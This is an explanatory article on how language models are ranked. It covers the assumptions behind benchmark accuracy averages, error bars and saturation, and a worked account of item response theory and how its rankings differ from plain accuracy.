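# Item response theory and pairwise voting as ways to rank language models

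## What does a benchmark average say about a language model?

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on one. Developers, customers and governments mostly judge which models are better by giving them all the same benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A model's score is usually the percentage it gets right, and a leaderboard ranks models by that percentage.

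Item response theory and crowdsourced comparison are two other widely used ways to rank models. Item response theory, which was developed for testing people, estimates a model's ability together with the properties of each question, such as its difficulty. Crowdsourced comparison needs no answer key. People see two models' answers side by side and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. Before judging either method, it helps to examine the assumptions that a plain percentage already relies on.

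### From answers to an average

An item is a single question or task in a benchmark. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for something people care about. In GSM8K, for example, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, the metric is whether the answer matches the key exactly, and together they stand in for multi-step mathematical reasoning. Exact matching, which scores each answer 1 or 0, is by far the most common metric and is at least part of the scoring in 81.3% of the benchmarks in the review.

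Put those marks in a table with one row per model and one column per item, and the result is a response matrix. Here is a small invented one:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Accuracy average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Model B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |

The accuracy average is the mean of a row, or the number of right answers divided by the number of items. Models A and B tie at 60%, although item 1 is the only one that both of them solved. Real matrices are much larger. *AI Measurement Science* (Truong and Koyejo, 2025) uses one with 4,416 models and 21,176 questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models. Averaging reduces its roughly 94 million cells to 4,416 numbers and loses the record of which models solved which questions.

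### What the average takes for granted

Ranking by accuracy treats every item as equally important. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, split evaluation into three steps (choose the items, score each one, combine the scores) and point out that the ordinary mean is only one way to do the last step. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) includes another, which weights each item by the inverse of the share of attempts that succeed. In the small matrix, all three models solved item 1, two solved item 2, and one solved each of the rest, so the weights are in the ratio 1 : 1.5 : 3 : 3 : 3. With the same answers, Models A and B are no longer tied: B scores 61%, A 48% and Model C 22%. Whether B deserves its lead depends on whether items 4 and 5 are hard because they demand more skill.

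Benchmark averages often include broken tasks. SWE-Bench Pro is a set of programming tasks that developers of leading models used as a main test, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct code because it lacks a detail the instructions never mentioned, and others let an incomplete fix pass. A plain average over the 731 public tasks gives each broken task the same weight as a sound one.

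Averaging over several benchmarks raises the weighting problem again. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, defines version 5.0 of its index in its methodology, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, as a weighted average of nine evaluations. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks and 15% of the weight, while HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions and 10%, so one Terminal-Bench-Science task moves the index about 21 times as far as one HLE-Diamond question. That may well be sensible, since a long scientific task probably carries more information than a short question, but it is a judgement by the people who built the index. The average also depends on what counts as one benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which uses models' benchmark averages to put them on a common scale, acknowledges that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight.

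A fair comparison of averages also requires every model to answer every item. If Model C had skipped items 4 and 5, its average over the items it attempted would be 67%, and it would top the table. Such gaps are normal. Truong and Koyejo's collection from HELM, a Stanford evaluation suite, covers 172 models and 217,268 questions, and they have to treat unattempted questions as missing. Developers also choose which scores to publish. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, or on the mathematics test MATH-500, the two benchmarks on which the Indian models do best. The missing scores probably don't mean that GPT-5.6 would fail MMLU, but an average can't include them.

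Finally, the items have to represent the tasks of interest. A benchmark is a sample of the many questions its makers could have asked, and Bean and colleagues found that at least 27% of benchmarks relied to some extent on convenience sampling, which means choosing items because they were easy to get. Their example is AIME, an American school mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model handles problems with large, awkward numbers.

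A skewed mix of topics has a similar effect. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, pruned overrepresented topics from benchmarks and recomputed the scores. Accuracy stayed comparatively stable on BoolQ, a reading test, but shifted substantially on PubMedQA, a medical one. Rankings can also change for reasons unrelated to content. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, moved models up to eight places on multiple-choice leaderboards with changes as small as reordering the answer options.

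### How precise is the average?

Suppose the sample is a good one. There is still luck in which questions happened to land in it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, imagines the items as random draws from an unlimited pool and asks how far the observed average is likely to fall from the average over the whole pool. The answer is the standard error. For items with marks of 0 or 1 it is

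√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of right answers and n the number of items. A model that gets 80% on 1,000 items has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000) = 0.0126, or about 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors either side, here from 77.5% to 82.5%. On 100 items the standard error is 4 points and the interval runs from 72% to 88%. Halving the error takes four times as many items.

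The formula assumes that items are independent, but often they are not. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several of its questions. When Miller accounted for this dependence in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP tripled.

Error estimates are also less reliable on small benchmarks. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of known difficulty and found that, with 100 items, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The estimates get worse when scores are near 0% or 100%. A model that answers all 15 problems of an AIME paper correctly has p = 1, so the formula gives an error of zero, even though 15 questions are too few to measure its accuracy exactly. Bowyer and colleagues recommend other intervals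 that avoid this, such as the Wilson interval.

Only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test to compare results. A standard error measures only the uncertainty from drawing a sample of items from a pool. It does not account for a badly chosen pool or faulty items, and testing the difference between two models requires a further calculation.

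### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when nearly all the leading models score close to the top, so the average can no longer be used to distinguish them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, require that the best models' scores be statistically indistinguishable and near the highest the benchmark seems to allow. If the scores are indistinguishable but low, the benchmark has stagnated, and a better generation of models may again differ in score.

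Akhtar and colleagues measure how close together the top models' scores are on a benchmark. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get R, then compute the index exp(−R²), which is near 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error. The index was 0.7 or more for 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied.

That count deserves some caution, because the saturation index uses the square root of the number of items to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy, and the five best averages run from 96.1% to 97.8%. With the square root, the index for this benchmark is about 0.89, close to the highest category. With the full 544 items, it is about 0.07. The best models' scores are close together either way,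 but how many benchmarks count as saturated depends a good deal on how one models the noise.

Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation on a sound test can mean that models have mastered the task. But a high average can also look like mastery when it isn't. Kelly and colleagues wrote questions in groups of four close variants and gave each model six tries at every question. On the ordinary average, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 91.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 97.8%. When credit requires a right answer on four tries at all four variants, their scores fall to 63.0% and 92.4%.

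The ceiling on a benchmark score is not always 100%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had failed to solve consistently. Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark. If those were all impossible, the real ceiling would be near 84%. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In at least one case its reasoning drew on release notes for the software it was fixing, so an extra point near the ceiling may come from memory.

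Models' correct solutions can still differ in ways that benchmark scores don't show. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment with items that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved. A judge model compared newer models with older ones in pairs, using only transcripts of correct solutions, and the researchers used its verdicts to predict how the newer models would do on harder items. The prediction error was 5.3 times smaller than with the saturated scores alone. However, the method did badly on the first reasoning models of early 2025, underestimating their ability.

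### Log-odds and the logistic function

Percentages are an awkward scale near 0% and 100%. A five-point rise removes a tenth of a model's errors if it starts at 50%, but five-sixths of them if it starts at 94%. Log-odds spread out the scores near both ends of the scale. The odds of an outcome with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
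|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 25% | 0.33 | −1.10 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 95% | 19 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |

On this scale, the step from 50% to 55% is 0.20 and the step from 94% to 99% is 1.84. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts log-odds x back to a probability. Its curve is S-shaped, passing through 50% at x = 0 and flattening towards 0% and 100% without reaching either, so any value of x gives a valid probability.

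In their simplest forms, item response theory and pairwise voting, the two alternatives to the average, both treat the log-odds of an outcome as the difference between two numbers. These are a model's ability and an item's difficulty in item response theory, and the scores of the two competing models in pairwise voting.

### Rank correlation

A rank correlation measures how closely the rankings from two methods agree. It is 1 when the order is the same, 0 when there is no relation, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. Spearman's ρ uses the difference d between each model's places in the two rankings. For n models without ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)). Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of models that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. If two rankings of five models differ only by a swap of two neighbours, ρ is 0.9 and τ is 0.8.

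Spearman correlation works for anything that can be ranked. Kelly and colleagues ranked 19 kinds of question by how well people did on them and again by how well models did. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.64, so models tended to do worse on the kinds of question that people found easy, such as counting objects in a picture.

A high Spearman's ρ can still mislead. Reversing the top five models in a list of 100 leaves ρ at 0.9998 but puts the fifth-best model first. Spearman's ρ also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. When Akhtar and colleagues recomputed their saturation index with the full number of items, the new ranking of benchmarks had a correlation of 0.92 with the old one, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category.

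### Two alternatives to the average

Item response theory starts from the same response matrix as the accuracy average, preferably one that covers many models. Hofmann and colleagues used results from 102 models to learn the properties of the items in six benchmarks. The method estimates each model's ability, as a number on an open-ended scale, and one or more parameters for each item. It can handle empty cells because it uses an item's estimated difficulty to interpret a right answer. A related approach uses whole benchmarks instead of single items. The best-known example is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The index combines models' scores on many benchmarks into a single capability scale.

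Crowdsourced comparison needs a record of which two models answered each prompt and which answer the voter preferred. The main source is Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A statistical model, usually the Bradley–Terry model, turns this record into one score per model. Only the difference between two scores is meaningful, and it gives the chance that voters will prefer one model to the other. The method does not require comparing every pair of models. The Arena data that Truong and Koyejo use includes 3,779 different pairings of 179 models, about a quarter of those possible. Since nobody marks the answers right or wrong, the scores reflect what voters liked on the prompts they typed.

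## How does item response theory turn answers into an ability score?

Item response theory starts with a formula for the probability that a model answers an item correctly. Researchers can't directly observe the model abilities and item parameters in this formula, so they look for the values that best fit the right and wrong answers in the response matrix.

### From one parameter to four

The simplest version, 1PL (short for "one-parameter logistic"), gives an item only a difficulty, b. The log-odds of a right answer are the ability minus the difficulty, so the probability is

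P = σ(θ − b),

where σ is the logistic function. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance. With one unit more ability it has a 73% chance, and with two units more, 88%. A harder item has the same S-shaped curve, moved to the right.

Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician who worked on school tests, published this formula in 1960, and many people call it the Rasch model. Truong and Koyejo point out that the formula was older. Rasch contributed the principle that a comparison between two test-takers should not depend on which item they answer. 1PL satisfies this principle because the odds of a right answer are e^(θ − b), so the difficulty b cancels out when we divide one model's odds by another's. If one model has an ability of 0.8 and another −0.2, the stronger model's odds are e¹, or about 2.7, times the weaker model's on every item.

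Items also differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones. The 2PL version adds a discrimination, a:

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

The curve's slope at θ = b is a/4, so a larger a makes it steeper there. If a = 2, a model one unit below the item's difficulty has a 12% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit above it has an 88% chance. If a = 0.5, the chances are 38% and 62%. The statistician Allan Birnbaum set out this version in 1968, in a book by Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick that became a standard reference.

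On a multiple-choice item, even a very weak model sometimes guesses right. The 3PL version therefore adds a floor, c, which is about 0.25 when there are four equally tempting options. The 4PL version adds a ceiling, d, as well:

P = c + (d − c)·σ(a(θ − b)).

Lord and a colleague, Mark Barton, studied the ceiling in 1981 as a way to allow for careless mistakes by strong students. With d = 1 the formula is 3PL. With c = 0 as well it is 2PL, and with a = 1 too it is 1PL again. Here are the chances of a right answer on an item of difficulty 0 as the parameters come in:

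| Version | θ = −2 | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1PL | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 2PL, a = 2 | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 3PL, a = 2, c = 0.25 | 26% | 34% | 62.5% | 91% | 99% |
| 4PL, a = 2, c = 0.25, d = 0.95 | 26% | 33% | 60% | 87% | 94% |

If an item has a floor c or a ceiling d, the chance that a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty answers correctly is halfway between c and d, instead of the even chance it would otherwise have.

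On benchmarks, the floor and ceiling often reflect faults in the items as well as guessing and carelessness. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fitted the 4PL formula to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. They note that the floor, c, can fall below the chance rate when most weak models choose the same wrong option. A low ceiling, d, means that even a very strong model would rarely match the answer key, perhaps because the key is wrong, the item is ambiguous, or the item is too hard for every model in the study. Most items (12,357 of 19,164) had a ceiling above 0.999, but 151 had a ceiling below 0.001.

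*Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of an item with a low ceiling. The question asks for two types of Turing machine, but the scoring accepts only one continuous stretch of the source passage, so a system cannot pick out two separate names.

Psychometricians disagree about how many parameters to use, partly for philosophical reasons. Rasch's followers hold that an item that doesn't fit 1PL is measuring something else, so the test-maker should discard it. Most other psychometricians would rather keep the item and describe it with a second or third parameter. Truong and Koyejo recommend the simple version where it fits adequately. Using fewer parameters also has a practical advantage for benchmarks, since each item's parameters have to come from one column of the response matrix. Land and Bikel's full 4PL fit has about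 80,000 parameters. To keep it stable, they first estimated the models' abilities with a more restricted formula and then fitted each item separately.

### Scoring one model

Suppose that the item parameters are already known and only the model's ability is missing. Take three 1PL items with difficulties −1, 0 and 1, and a model that solves the two easier items and misses the hardest. For any candidate value of θ, the formula gives the probability of exactly these answers. That probability, as a function of θ, is the likelihood:

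L(θ) = σ(θ + 1) · σ(θ) · [1 − σ(θ − 1)].

The maximum likelihood estimate of ability is the θ that makes L largest.

| θ | Chance on item 1 | Chance on item 2 | Chance on item 3 | Expected number right | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 27% | 12% | 0.89 | 0.118 |
| 0 | 73% | 50% | 27% | 1.50 | 0.267 |
| 0.80 | 86% | 69% | 45% | 2.00 | 0.326 |
| 1 | 88% | 73% | 50% | 2.11 | 0.322 |
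| 2 | 95% | 88% | 73% | 2.56 | 0.226 |

The likelihood peaks at about 0.80, where the expected number right equals the actual number, 2. This is no coincidence. With y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the logarithm of the likelihood is

ℓ(θ) = Σ [y(θ − b) − ln(1 + e^(θ − b))],

and its slope is Σ(y − P), the actual number right minus the expected number right. While the model has done better than θ predicts, the slope is positive and a higher θ fits better. At the peak the slope is zero, so the estimate solves

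σ(θ + 1) + σ(θ) + σ(θ − 1) = 2.

No algebraic trick is needed. A computer tries a value, compares the two sides and adjusts.

Under 1PL, the ability estimate doesn't depend on which two items the model solved. If it had missed the easiest item and solved the other two, the likelihood would be about 7.4 times lower at every θ, because that pattern is less expected, but it would still peak at 0.80. Under 2PL, the equation becomes Σ a(y − P) = 0, so the estimate depends on which items the model solved.

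Three items give only a rough estimate of ability. These answers are 82% as likely at θ = 0 as at the best estimate, and 69% as likely at θ = 2. If the model had solved all three items, the estimate would be infinite, because the equation would require an expected number right of 3, which no finite θ can give.

The usual remedy is a prior, a distribution that describes which abilities are plausible before anyone sees the answers. The common choice is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It subtracts θ from the slope, so the equation for two right answers becomes

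2 − expected number right − θ = 0.

The prior lowers the most probable ability from 0.80 to 0.30, and a perfect score gives 0.93 instead of infinity. The effect is large because there are only three answers. It would be much smaller on a benchmark with hundreds of informative items.

### Why the scale has no natural zero or unit

An ability of 0.80 has meaning only relative to the difficulties of the items. If we add 100 to the model's ability and to the difficulty of every item, each θ − b stays the same. The model now has an ability of 100.8 and the items have difficulties of 99, 100 and 101, but the formula predicts the same answers, so we can't tell the two versions apart however much data we collect. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability.

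Under 1PL only the zero is arbitrary, because setting every discrimination to 1 fixes the unit. Under 2PL the unit is arbitrary too, because doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving all the discriminations leaves a(θ − b) unchanged. The direction is also arbitrary, since reversing the sign of all three keeps every prediction the same but reverses the ranking. Most researchers prevent this reversal by requiring discriminations to be positive. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) prove in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* that, under that requirement and apart from trivial cases, any two solutions with the same predictions rank the models in the same order.

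The zero and the unit still need a convention. The usual one gives the models' abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Land and Bikel build it into the fit by adding a penalty of

10 × [(mean ability)² + (standard deviation − 1)²],

which pulls the abilities towards that scale without changing how well the formula can fit the answers. Another option is to fix the difficulty of one item and measure everything else from there.

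By the usual convention, a θ of 1.2 means 1.2 standard deviations above the average of the group in the study. In human testing, that group can be a large sample from a known population, but for language models it is whatever models the researchers assembled. Suppose a study has a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone adds an equal number of weaker models with a mean of −2 and the same spread. The combined group has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1.41. After rescaling, a model whose ability was 0 now has an ability of 0.71, although its answers have not changed. So ability values from two studies are not comparable unless something links their scales.

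### Estimating abilities and items together

When a benchmark is new, both the models' abilities and the items' difficulties are unknown. The obvious approach, joint maximum likelihood, estimates all the abilities and item parameters at once. Truong and Koyejo demonstrate it on simulated 1PL data with 100 models and 50 items. They start every parameter at zero and run 500 rounds of updates. In each round, they raise a model's estimated ability if it solved more items than expected, raise an item's estimated difficulty if fewer models solved it than expected, and then recentre the scale.

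Joint maximum likelihood gives biased item estimates on a short test no matter how many models take it, because each extra model adds another unknown ability. According to Truong and Koyejo, the bias is small in practice for benchmarks with more than 100 items.

Marginal maximum likelihood avoids the problem by estimating the item parameters before the abilities. It treats the abilities as draws from a bell curve and calculates how probable each model's answers would be for a model drawn at random. It chooses the item parameters that make the whole response matrix most probable, then uses them to score each model.

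In a coarse version of the calculation, ability can only be −1, 0 or 1, with prior probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. For the model with two right answers, the likelihoods at those abilities are 0.118, 0.267 and 0.322. Their average, weighted by the prior probabilities, is 0.244, which is the model's marginal likelihood. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior probability and dividing by 0.244 gives the probability of each ability given the answers. The results are 12% for −1, 55% for 0 and 33% for 1.

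The standard procedure for marginal maximum likelihood is the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which repeats two steps. First, it calculates the probability that each model has each ability level, usually on a fine grid of levels. Then, under 1PL, it adjusts each item's difficulty until the expected number of models solving it matches the actual number. The new difficulties change the probabilities, so the algorithm repeats both steps until the values barely change.

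Markov chain Monte Carlo produces a large collection of plausible parameter sets rather than a single best estimate, and more probable values turn up in it more often. A simple version starts from a guess and, at each step, proposes a small random change to all the parameters. If the change makes them more probable, given the answers and the prior, the algorithm accepts it. If the new values are half as probable as the old ones, it accepts them half the time. Truong and Koyejo's demonstration discards the first 1,000 steps and then keeps every second set from the next 4,000. A model's estimated ability is its average across the kept sets, and the spread measures the uncertainty. The method takes a lot of computing time because each step has to evaluate the whole response matrix.

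Variational inference approximates the distribution of the parameters faster than sampling does. It picks a family of simple distributions and finds the member closest to the true distribution, which usually has a complicated shape. This turns a sampling problem into an optimisation problem. Rodriguez and colleagues use a separate bell curve for each ability, difficulty and discrimination, and adjust the curves' centres and widths. Separate curves cannot represent links between parameters, such as an ability and a difficulty that could both be a little higher, so the estimated uncertainties can be too small.

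Neural estimators use a neural network trained to take a model's answers and return an estimate of its ability, often with an uncertainty. Training takes a lot of computation, but the trained network can score another model in a single pass. A related approach trains a network to predict an item's parameters from its text, which gives a provisional difficulty for a question that no model has attempted. Both kinds of network can be inaccurate on models or items unlike those in their training data.

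The speed of fitting these models has become a constraint. Qu and colleagues fitted 2PL to six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with 2,211 models and up to 12,032 items. Their method replaces the likelihood function, which is hard to optimize, with a quadratic function that touches it at the current estimates. It then updates the estimates by ordinary least squares and repeats the process with a new quadratic. It was 41 to 86 times faster than the quickest alternative, and a widely used EM program failed to converge on four of the six benchmarks.

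### What the formula assumes

All the versions above give each model a single ability. If one model were strong in mathematics and weak in law, and another had the opposite profile, a single θ would put both near the middle and predict their answers poorly in both subjects. Researchers can check for this problem by testing whether one shared pattern accounts for most of the correlation between items or whether the items fall into groups. If they do, a multidimensional version can give each model several abilities and weight them differently for each item. Producing a single ranking then requires deciding how to combine the abilities.

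The likelihood also multiplies the probabilities of separate answers, which is valid only if the answers are independent given ability. This means that among models of equal ability, success on one item doesn't help predict success on another. Answers can still be correlated across models of different ability, since strong models tend to solve items that weak models miss. Groups of questions about the same passage, as in DROP, probably violate the independence assumption.

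Duplicate items distort the ability estimate. If we add an exact copy of the middle item to the three-item test, the model gives the same right answer again, which adds no new information. But the equation now counts three right answers out of four, and the estimate rises from 0.80 to 1.22.

Different models' answers should also be independent of each other. That is a reasonable assumption for strangers sitting an exam, but less so for language models, many of which are variants of the same original. Land and Bikel chose their 114 models so that the correlation between any two models' patterns of right and wrong answers was below 0.8. This removes near-copies, but pairs just under the limit can still have many similarities in how they answer.

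A person might answer the same question differently on another day, but some language models, on settings that remove randomness, give nearly the same answer every time. For such a model, a 70% chance of success on an item is better read as meaning that models of this ability solve about 70% of items with these parameters. It can't mean that the model would succeed on 70% of repeated tries. On this reading, the uncertainty comes from what the formula leaves out about the model and the item.

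### The first studies of language systems

In *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) brought the method to language processing with a scale based on people's answers. They took 180 pairs of sentences from SNLI, a dataset where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. All five original annotators had agreed on the label for half the pairs, and four of the five had agreed for the other half. About 1,000 online workers then labeled each half.

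The workers' answers reflected a separate ability for recognising each of the three relations, so the researchers built separate scales. They dropped items whose curves were nearly flat or did not fit the formula, and kept 124 of the 180. They could not build a usable scale for pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first but one annotator had disagreed.

They then tested an LSTM, an older type of neural network, on the remaining items:

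| Relation and original agreement | Accuracy | Ability (θ) | Percentile among workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows, five of five | 96.5% | −0.13 | 45th |
| Contradicts, five of five | 87.9% | 1.54 | 94th |
| Neither, five of five | 88.0% | 0.42 | 66th |
| Contradicts, four of five | 78.9% | 1.78 | 96th |
| Neither, four of five | 83.0% | 0.44 | 67th |

The system got its lowest ability score where its accuracy was highest, because people also found those items easy. For the "neither" pairs, accuracy was five points lower on the harder set but ability barely changed, as it should with a method that adjusts for difficulty. The comparison is a little rough because the accuracies come from a larger pool of SNLI pairs, while each ability score is based on a few dozen items at most.

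Five years later, Rodriguez and colleagues used the answers of competing systems instead of a human sample. Their data came from the leaderboard of SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test, and covered 161 systems and 11,873 questions. They first hid 10% of the responses and tried to predict them. All their item response models did better than logistic regression, a standard statistical method, even when the regression also used features of the question text. The item response model with several abilities per system did best.

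Rodriguez and colleagues also checked how stable the rankings were. They drew two samples of questions with no overlap, ranked the systems on each, and measured the agreement with Kendall's τ. Rankings by ability agreed more closely than rankings by accuracy, and the advantage was largest when the samples were small. The researchers call the gain modest, and it comes from a single dataset. Stability also doesn't show that a ranking is correct.

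Their most useful result may be a way to find bad questions. Unlike most researchers, they allowed a question's discrimination to be negative, meaning that stronger systems are less likely to answer it correctly. They inspected 60 questions, ten from each of six groups, and found far more errors among those with negative discrimination than among ordinary ones. The answer key marked one question as unanswerable although the passage contained the answer. However, the three people who checked the questions agreed only moderately, so the exact error rates are uncertain.

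Vania, Htut and colleagues compared whole datasets in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (2021). They saved 18 models at five stages of training each, ran them on 29 English-language test sets, and treated the resulting 90 sets of answers as coming from 90 test-takers. This gave them a wide range of ability, but five stages of the same model are hardly independent. They fitted a single 3PL model to all the answers by variational inference.

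To find out which datasets could still measure progress, Vania and colleagues calculated the slope of each item's curve at the ability of the best model. Where the curve is steep, a slightly better model has a noticeably better chance of answering correctly. On a 1PL item, the slope is 0.25 when ability equals difficulty and only 0.045 when ability is three units higher. By this measure, Quoref, HellaSwag and MC-TACO had the most room left to measure progress, while SNLI, MNLI and CommitmentBank were largely saturated. When Vania and colleagues refitted the formula without the four strongest models, the datasets' slopes had a correlation of 0.955 with the original ones, so the result did not depend much on those four models.

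The gap between human and model accuracy would have been a poor substitute for the slope measure. Across the 22 datasets with a human score, the correlation between the two was only 0.21. Models can score far below people on a dataset even when few of its items separate one strong model from another.

On about 4% of the items in Vania and colleagues' data, all 90 sets of answers were right or all were wrong. Such an item was very easy or very hard for the group, but the answers provide no evidence about its discrimination, so its estimated discrimination comes mainly from the prior. Leaving these items out hardly changed the results for the datasets.

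## When does an item response ranking differ from an accuracy ranking?

When every model has answered every item, the two rankings can differ only if some right answers count for more than others. Under 1PL all right answers count the same, so ranking models by ability gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. Under 2PL and 3PL the weights vary, so the order can differ.

### Why 1PL keeps the accuracy order

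The 1PL ability estimate is the θ at which the expected number of correct answers, Σσ(θ − b), equals the actual number. If all the models answered the same items, this sum is the same increasing function of θ for every model. A model with more correct answers therefore always gets a higher ability estimate, and models with the same number of correct answers tie.

Statisticians call the number right a sufficient statistic for ability, meaning that once we know it, the rest of the answer pattern tells us nothing more about θ. The likelihood shows why. With r for the number right, it equals

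e^(θr − Σyb) / Π(1 + e^(θ − b)).

The choice of solved items affects only Σyb, the sum of their difficulties. That sum doesn't involve θ, so changing it rescales the whole likelihood curve without moving its peak, as in the earlier three-item test.

A prior doesn't change the order either, as long as it is the same for every model. Models A and B in the first small matrix each solved three of the five items, so they would still tie under 1PL, even though B solved items that the other models missed.

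### Why 2PL can change it

Rearranged, the 2PL equation for ability is

Σ a·y = Σ a·σ(a(θ − b)).

The left side adds up the discriminations of the items the model solved. The right side is again the same rising function of θ for every model, so the models rank in order of the sum on the left. Lacourly, San Martín and colleagues (2018) prove in *IRT scoring and the principle of consistent order* that this order also holds with a prior, whether the reported ability is the mean, the median or the most probable value.

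Take three items of difficulty 0 with discriminations of 0.5, 1 and 2:

| Items solved | Accuracy | Sum of discriminations | Ability (θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 67% | 1.5 | −0.19 |
| Third only | 33% | 2.0 | 0.19 |
| First and third | 67% | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| Second and third | 67% | 3.0 | 1.35 |

The models in the first and last rows each got two items right, but their abilities differ by about 1.5 units. The model that solved only the third item ranks above the one that solved the other two, despite having half the accuracy.

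*Microstate Response Model* (Lee and Jo, 2026) converts such sums to the scale of the number of correct answers by multiplying by the number of items and dividing by the total discrimination. On that scale, the model in the first row scores 1.29 out of 3 and the model in the last row 2.57.

### Do hard items count for more?

Item response theory gives more credit for hard items when models answer different items, as in the adaptive tests that Hofmann and colleagues study. They say that solving an easy item affects the ability estimate differently from solving a hard one. People often explain item response theory this way, but the explanation needs qualifying when all the models answer the same items, because difficulty does not appear in the 2PL sum.

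At a given θ, a right answer adds a(1 − P) to the slope of the log-likelihood and a wrong answer subtracts aP, so the difference between them is a, whatever the item's difficulty. On an easy item, P is close to 1, so a right answer adds little and a wrong answer subtracts nearly a. On a hard item, P is close to 0 and the reverse is true.

Suppose we keep the discriminations of 0.5, 1 and 2 but change the difficulties to 2, 0 and −1. A model that solves only the two hardest items now has an estimated ability of −0.89, and one that solves only the two easiest has 1.41. Changing the difficulties moves both estimates but can't change their order.

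Hard items count for more under 2PL if they also have higher discriminations. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares two models that both score 83.3% on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, but have abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the first model's success on harder items, but they also say that those items were more discriminating, which is probably the better explanation. Discrimination does not always rise with difficulty, and it did not do so steadily in the mathematics exam that Lacourly and colleagues studied.

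### How a guessing floor changes the weights

Under 3PL, the weight of an item depends on the model's ability as well as on the item. The estimate solves Σ w(y − P) = 0, with

w = a(P − c)/(P(1 − c)) = a·σ(a(θ − b))/P.

One way to read this is to imagine that a model knows the answer with probability σ(a(θ − b)) and otherwise guesses, with a probability c of guessing correctly. Then w is the discrimination multiplied by the probability that a right answer was not a guess. Here are the weights for items with a discrimination of 1 and a floor of 0.25:

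| Ability | Difficulty −1 | Difficulty 0 | Difficulty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

In every row, the hardest item has the lowest weight, contrary to the usual claim that hard items count more. This makes sense because a right answer to a question well above a model's level is more likely to be luck.

The effect can be large on a short test. With these three items, a model that misses only the hardest gets an ability of 0.50, and one that misses only the easiest gets −0.52. Under 1PL both would get 0.80. A ceiling on the probability of a correct answer has a similar effect on wrong answers, because it makes a strong model's miss on an easy item look more like a slip.

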